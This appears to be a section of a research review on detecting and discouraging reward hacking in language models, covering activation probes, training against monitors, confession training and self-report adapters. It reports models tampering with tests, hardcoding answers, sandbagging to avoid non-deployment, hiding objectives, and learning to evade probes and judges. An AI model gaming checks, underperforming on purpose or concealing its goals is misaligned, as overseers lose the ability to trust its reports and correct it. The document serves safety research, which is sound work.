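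### Error rates and costs

For *HACKTRACE* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve programming problems. GPT-5.4 labelled most of them by examining the final files and test results. It counted an attempt as a hack if Qwen had tampered with the tests, written the expected outputs into its code or otherwise bypassed the evaluation. A person working with a language model checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97% of them.

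Jiang and colleagues' main probe scores every token as the model writes it and averages the eight highest scores. They calculated AUROC separately for each of 239 unseen problems, so a detector could not do well just by recognising problems where cheating is likely.

| Detector | AUROC | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.987 | 0 | 3.2 ms |
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0 | 1.2 ms |
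| Activations and file features combined | 0.997 | 0 | 8.4 ms |
| Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a monitor | 0.785 | 1,140 | 35.7 ms |

The combined detector caught 99% of hacks at a 1% false positive rate, but the activations added little to what a simple program could learn from the files. The prompted monitor was a small model, so its poor score is weak evidence of how a frontier model would do. Even this monitor scored 0.995 where the agent could not edit the tests.

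Jiang and colleagues had to prompt the model to cheat. Their instructions told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and, where the tests were read-only, explicitly allowed it to print the expected answers. Without that permission, it cheated on only about 1% of attempts at the read-only problems. In the test set, about 20% of attempts were hacks. At that rate, 96% of the flags from a detector with these error rates would be correct, but only half would be if hacks made up 1% of attempts.

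The choice of labels also made a large difference. When the agent could edit the tests, a hack could still fail if the agent left another test in place. Detectors trained only on successful hacks treated these failed attempts as harmless, and their AUROC for hacking attempts fell to between 0.13 and 0.65. Activation-based detectors trained on all attempts scored at least 0.96. An auditor who looks only for suspiciously high scores would also miss the failed attempts.

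Some high scores in other studies may reflect easier comparisons. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) finetuned one copy of a model on reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier on activations from both. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels identify which copy wrote a response, not whether the response contains a hack. The classifier could therefore learn to recognise the finetuning, as one sandbagging probe did.

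*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that a probe detected reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.998 in an experiment with an intentionally faulty grader. The model cheated by copying a wrong answer from the prompt, so a program that compared the model's answer with the one in the prompt caught every case. When the grader required visible working, the model solved the problems honestly instead of disguising the copy. The experiment used one tiny model and a simple arithmetic task, but it shows why researchers should compare a probe with the simplest available check.

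### How early the signal appears

In the arithmetic experiment, a probe applied just before the model began to answer did little better than chance (0.565), apparently because the decision to copy formed only as the model wrote. Jiang and colleagues' probe had more information because it was applied partway through an answer. At three quarters of the final turn it reached 0.949, ahead of a method that interrupts the model to ask whether it has been truthful (0.902). However, that point is defined by progress through the turn, so the model may already have written the hack by then.

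Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) examined much longer runs, of up to 120 turns, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that no honest solution could pass. Scores along their hacking direction became volatile shortly before the model wrote about a hack or carried one out. A monitor that averages scores over a long stretch could miss this volatility.

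### Whether the model "knows"

Goodfire says that models "know" when they are reward hacking. Its evidence includes the internet texts that most strongly activate the direction. One describes computers built to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another describes an AI system that hid information in images to cheat. These texts have little in common with the synthetic code examples, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure.

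But this signal also appears when the model only reads about cheating, just as some lie probes respond to talk about deception. The probe might therefore flag an honest agent that notices a loophole and chooses not to exploit it.

To address this problem, Meek and colleagues compared passages in which the model moved towards a hack with passages in which it explicitly declined one. They computed a direction for each kind of passage relative to the rest of the reasoning, and the two directions overlapped (a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical). Both kinds of passage tend to come just before the model acts, so part of an apparent hacking signal may only indicate that a decision is near. They subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part.

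They then tested whether the remaining direction affects behaviour. One method, activation capping, intervenes only when the activation h extends too far along the unit-length hacking direction v:

h′ = h − max(0, v · h − τ) v

If the threshold τ is 3, the cap subtracts 2 units of v when v · h is 5 and nothing when v · h is 2. Without intervention, the model hacked 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the uncorrupted versions. Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. Another vector eliminated hacking when the researchers added it at every token, but they had optimised it to make the model decline, so its success is weaker evidence of how the model normally decides. A written list of rules against reward hacking reduced the rate to 2%.

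Capping is good evidence that the direction influences hacking, but the direction may represent something broader. When the researchers steered the model towards it during short story writing, the characters lied more often. The vectors from the coding tasks also reduced hacking in written answers that involved no code, which would fit either a general concept of cheating or a general tendency towards dishonesty.

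Evidence that a model knows it is cheating should show that it represents its answer as wrong and also expects the grader to accept it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes separate probes for these two judgements and a third for reasoning about exploits. Its test cases include honest solutions, hacks and ordinary failures, so researchers can check whether the two judgements vary independently. Even a model that makes both judgements might regard the shortcut as permitted, as it was in Jiang and colleagues' read-only tasks.

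### Hacks that only one kind of evidence reveals

Written reasoning can leave out most reward hacks. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on prompts with hints about which wrong answer would earn a reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses exploited the hint without mentioning it. The researchers planted these hints, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents conceal hacks in real work.

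*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* tested whether activations can reveal cheating that a monitor of the model's reasoning misses. The researchers rewarded models for completing programming tasks and for satisfying such a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat, but linear probes on the activations behind that reasoning still detected the cheating with high recall. Recall doesn't measure how many honest answers the probes would flag.

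Jiang and colleagues trained a model against a simpler text detector based on word frequencies. The detector then gave 339 of 344 shortcuts a low score, mainly because the model had stopped writing comments in its code. Their activation probe, which was not used in this training, flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

Activation probes can also miss reward hacks. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write biographies under a reward that favoured detail, and the model learned to invent facts. Their probe detected 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged in the biographies. Using a strong language model's judgement of the biographies as a training penalty, along with some other adjustments, suppressed the inventions completely. This suggests that the text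 contained evidence of hacks that the probe missed, though the researchers did not count how many hacks each monitor caught that the other missed.

### Using the detector as a training signal

A developer that can detect reward hacking may want to penalise it. If r is the task reward, s the detector's score and λ the strength of the penalty, the model receives:

r′ = r − λs

The model can increase this reward by giving up the hack, by finding a different hack that the detector misses, or by changing its activations so that the same hack scores lower. In the last two cases, the detector underestimates how much the model cheats. Booth writes that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

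In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire gave Qwen3.5-9B number puzzles and a file with the answers, which they told it not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. A penalty based on activations nearly eliminated this, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. Some of that success may have come from another shortcut, because the prompt gave a range for each answer and the answer was always the lowest value in that range.

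How much accuracy the probe lost depended heavily on how training used its score. In one version, the score only changed the reward, so the model learned which actions to avoid. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. In another version, training also adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the score, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57. A new probe fitted to the trained model reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

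This is encouraging, but the researchers measured accuracy on responses written by the untrained model. The result shows that a probe can still detect the old way of cheating in the trained model's activations, though it may not recognise a new one. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of hacks.

Wong and colleagues got a worse result, even though they used the probe's score only as a penalty on the reward. In their coding task, the model could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Most runs with a probe penalty still ended in reward hacking. The model first found hacks that the probe had never detected well, and only later shifted its activations to lower the score further.

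A language model used as a judge did not solve the problem either, because the trained models learned to surround their hacks with reassuring explanations and printed test results. The judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time but made random errors did as well as the real ones or better, because their errors had no pattern to exploit. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be once a model has trained against it.

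In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, strong penalties based on the activation probe cut the share of passing solutions that were hacks from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the probe remained accurate. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.5), about 81% of passing solutions were still hacks, because passing the tests earned 1 point and even a fully detected hack kept half of it, while an honest attempt that failed earned nothing.

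The probes' different training data may explain much of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues trained their probe on hacks by the same model on similar problems, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their basic probe on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues built a probe from hacks in the coding task itself, it suppressed hacking too. But in new training runs the activations still shifted away from that probe, so a developer could end up with less hacking but a less reliable detector.

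Several measures reduce this risk. Wong and colleagues discarded flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, which prevented the shift in activations, although some runs still learned hacks that the probe missed. For an earlier project on hallucinations, Goodfire ran its probes on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training cannot change. The model being trained can still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. When Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy to discourage harmful answers, extended training produced long moralising passages and repeated refusals.

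A developer can also use the flags to find and repair faulty tasks while keeping the detector's scores out of the reward, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If the developer trains against one detector, it needs a second one, preferably using different evidence, to check the result. In Wong and colleagues' work, the judges held out of training failed along with the one used in training. Jiang and colleagues' held-out activation probe still caught the hacks that had evaded a text detector.

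## Confessions: training models to report their own misbehaviour

Penalising a model for detected reward hacking gives it an incentive to hide the behaviour. OpenAI has instead tried rewarding a model for admitting what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers a request and then writes a confession, a separate report on whether the answer followed the model's instructions.

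### Two separate rewards

A system message asks for the confession once the model has answered. The confession has three parts:

- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an analysis of whether it followed each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the word-count requirement.

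During training, the model receives a reward for its answer based on correctness, helpfulness and other qualities. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. The confession's score never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can be rewarded both for its answer and for admitting that it cheated.

The reward model judges whether the evidence supports the model's confession. This doesn't require reliable labels for whether the answer broke a rule, which would let OpenAI penalise violations directly. OpenAI could therefore add confessions to all of its reinforcement learning, as Barak, Wu and colleagues point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026). A model trained that way would be less likely to learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

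### Why honesty might be the easiest policy

Barak and colleagues, who helped develop the method, accept that a model might be able to fool the confession's reward model. They argue that honesty will usually earn more anyway. Suppose that an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing, and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model then earns more by hacking. When it writes the confession, it faces a different choice, and honesty pays if:

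P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

Even if the judge accepts half of all false denials, the model gets more reward on average by admitting the hack, as long as the judge accepts more than half of true admissions. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it cheated and the judge has only one claim to check.

OpenAI tested this on the sentence-length tasks, using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly 100% of its violations.

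The argument suits this task because even a judge that counts badly can check a specific miscounted sentence. It is weaker for sandbagging, because the judge may have no evidence that makes an admission more convincing than a denial.

### What the model confessed and what it missed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike its confession training, designed to provoke scheming, reward hacking, hallucination and broken instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all runs, not of violations. If v is the share of runs with a violation, then:

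detection rate = 1 − 0.044 / v

The share of violations the model confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved, so the 4.4% figure doesn't mean that confessions reveal 95.6% of misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in half of the runs, it confessed to about 91% of its violations, but only 56% if it misbehaved in 10% of runs.

According to OpenAI, almost all the misses happened because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or did not realise it had made a mistake.

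Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model much more likely to say, when it had misbehaved, that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. When it had not misbehaved, it mostly said so or did not mention misbehaviour, and training had little effect on this.

Sandbagging was an exception. In this test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and its confessions appeared to get worse with training. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the motive an auditor needs to know, which was to stay below the threshold.

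### How a confession differs from a chain of thought

A model writes a confession after its answer, so the confession cannot improve the answer the way a chain of thought can, and training rewards the confession only for honesty. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought before answering. They could therefore help with a model like Astra, which often leaves incriminating details out of its reasoning.

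The model that writes the confession can also use the activations behind its own answer, which are unavailable to an outside monitor that reads only the transcript. Barak and colleagues had not yet measured how much this helps.

A confession has a fixed structure, however, and may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor given confessions often did worse than one given the chain of thought on the kind of tests that OpenAI later used for Astra, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests check whether a hint influenced the answer, and a model may not treat following a hint as a violation.

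These results come from a small-scale proof of concept, not a released model. OpenAI has since named confessions as a possible alternative to monitoring the chain of thought, but neither monitor in its sandbagging tests of Astra used confessions.

### From factual errors to hidden objectives

*Spilling the Beans* tests a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning. The training set has 770 short conversations, built from 385 school-level questions that are each answered once correctly and once incorrectly. In each conversation, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Nothing in the training mentions hidden objectives.

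The researchers trained GPT-4.1 this way and gave it four longer tasks. In each, the system prompt gave the model a hidden objective, such as secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked directly, the trained model reliably admitted it had one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.98 out of 1, and its false positive rate was 0% to 1%. Without this training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0.

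The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, this share did not fall when the researchers gave the model an innocent decoy objective to admit to instead.

Two further experiments suggest that the training worked because the model carried over a habit of reporting its own beliefs, rather than a skill at spotting errors. In the first, the model learned to admit errors that someone else had written into the conversation, but not to make them itself, and it revealed no details of its objectives. The second used very hard questions on which the model was confidently wrong. Training it to admit errors as judged by the true answers mostly failed to make it honest about hidden objectives, whereas training it to admit errors as judged by its own mistaken beliefs restored much of the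 effect.

The training also made the model less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with a user's, with the rate falling from 72% to 61%. The order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, so some of the confessions may reflect this weaker obedience. The researchers think it contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

### Models trained to deny

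A model can easily report an objective in its prompt, because it can reread the prompt. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) worked with a harder case, the Llama copy of the hidden-objective model. They trained an "honest persona" in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. The software switches the adapter on only after the model has answered, so the adapter cannot affect the answer. The persona then reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail.

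| Reviewer | Responses using a planted bias that it flagged | Clean responses that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective model, no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Original Llama, no adapter | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Hidden-objective model with honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

A version trained without any topics related to reward hacking did equally well overall. In many reviews, the persona also named the fictional bias behind the response. None of its training examples contained these biases, so it must have drawn on what the model had learned earlier.

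The detection rates are less conclusive. Dietz and colleagues tried two to four wordings of the review instruction for each version and reported the best. The original Llama had no training as a reviewer, so its lower score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the hidden-objective model's own knowledge. That model's training documents, which describe its biases, may also have raised its score.

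### One adapter for many finetuned models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter to work on many models. They finetuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have hundreds of known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks, and trained the adapter to make each copy describe its own behaviours. They then attached the adapter to models made in other ways.

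AuditBench's investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool in the same comparison. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this, because text completion with a helper model reached 58.0% in the results Sheshadri and colleagues published for AuditBench.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that someone could have built by abusing a company's finetuning service. These models answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer are encoded, but behave normally in plain text. A summary of the adapter's reports listed the hidden behaviour among its top five guesses in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports mentioned that the models were willing to help with harmful requests, but never mentioned the encoding.

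With the adapter, the Llama copy of the hidden-objective model reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the objective that connected them. The two sandbagging models from the UK AISI game reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses with the adapter, but AuditBench models that do not sandbag also did so in 15.8% of theirs. A single such report is therefore weak evidence, and the reports did not identify which tasks the sandbagging models were failing on purpose.

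The adapter works less well on faults the model already had when the adapter's training began. In a test of two behaviours, models described a behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses if they had learned it after the adapter's training, and in 8% to 10% if they had it beforehand. An auditor would therefore want an adapter trained on a version of the model from before the fault arose.

### Side effects of ordinary finetuning

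All these faults were planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, came closer to natural ones by downloading 213 finetuned models that other people had published. They compared each with its original on 1,523 safety prompts, then trained adapters to report whether finetuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither in a given category of harm. Their own design processes the original model's output and the change caused by finetuning separately. The table shows how often it was right about models it had not seen in training:

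| Categories of harm | Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Seen in training | Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| New | Adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| New | Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |

Self-report therefore added about seven or eight percentage points in three of the comparisons and almost nothing in the fourth. A classifier trained on the same models' activations was competitive and did better on average in one of Yoshida and colleagues' three settings. Unlike a classifier, the adapter can also describe the change in words, and it was clearly better at this than the models without an adapter.

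### Asking a student instead

A developer could also question a weaker model that has learned from the suspect one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied the 14 AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had been trained by imitation not to confess. For each one, they trained a fresh copy of Llama, the student, to match the suspect model's word choices on everyday requests. Under the most direct questioning, the suspect models confessed 22% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the students.

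The students seem to have picked up the behaviour faster than the habit of hiding it. Removing every response that displayed the behaviour did not significantly change the confession rates, so visible examples were not the main cause. The 65% averages each student's best result during training, which raises the figure. However, a student of a harmless model, judged the same way, confessed at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviours and 16.5% for the other two.

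The gains were much smaller for models with contrastive concealment training and for a small Llama model used as the student. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the contrastive models had lost much of their awareness of their own behaviour. The researchers left out the demonstration-trained models because these rarely describe their behaviours even before concealment training.

### False confessions

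Most of these planted-fault studies use Llama 3.3 70B, which is prone to false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about AuditBench traits it had never been trained to have. It falsely confessed to four of them, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. An auditor should therefore ask a comparable harmless model the same questions before treating an admission as evidence.

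The introspection adapter makes this problem worse. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate, because models with none of the behaviours from the adapter's training often claim to have one.

### Would a deceptive model confess?

Models have often confessed despite pressure to conceal, though a model that deceives in its answer might also deceive in its report. OpenAI's model admitted to misbehaviour that it had hidden in its answers, the GPT-4.1 agents disclosed what they had been explicitly told to keep secret, and the honest persona revealed biases that its model had learned to deny. In these cases, the models concealed things out of habit or on instruction, and a different kind of training could override that.

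A model that hides a goal to protect it would have more to lose by confessing. Confessing doesn't lower the reward for its answer, but a developer who reads the confession could retrain the model to remove the goal. The argument that honesty is the easiest policy doesn't account for this risk. Such a model could also earn most of the confession reward by admitting to ordinary shortcuts, which the judge can check, while omitting the goal, which the judge has no evidence of.

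The hidden-objective model's reports were incomplete in this way, naming 16 biases but not the objective. The omission may come from the adapter's training, which taught it to report only one behaviour per model, rather than from a choice to protect the objective. Researchers cannot yet properly test the second, more worrying explanation because, as Prasanna and colleagues note, no existing model organism reliably evades audits strategically.
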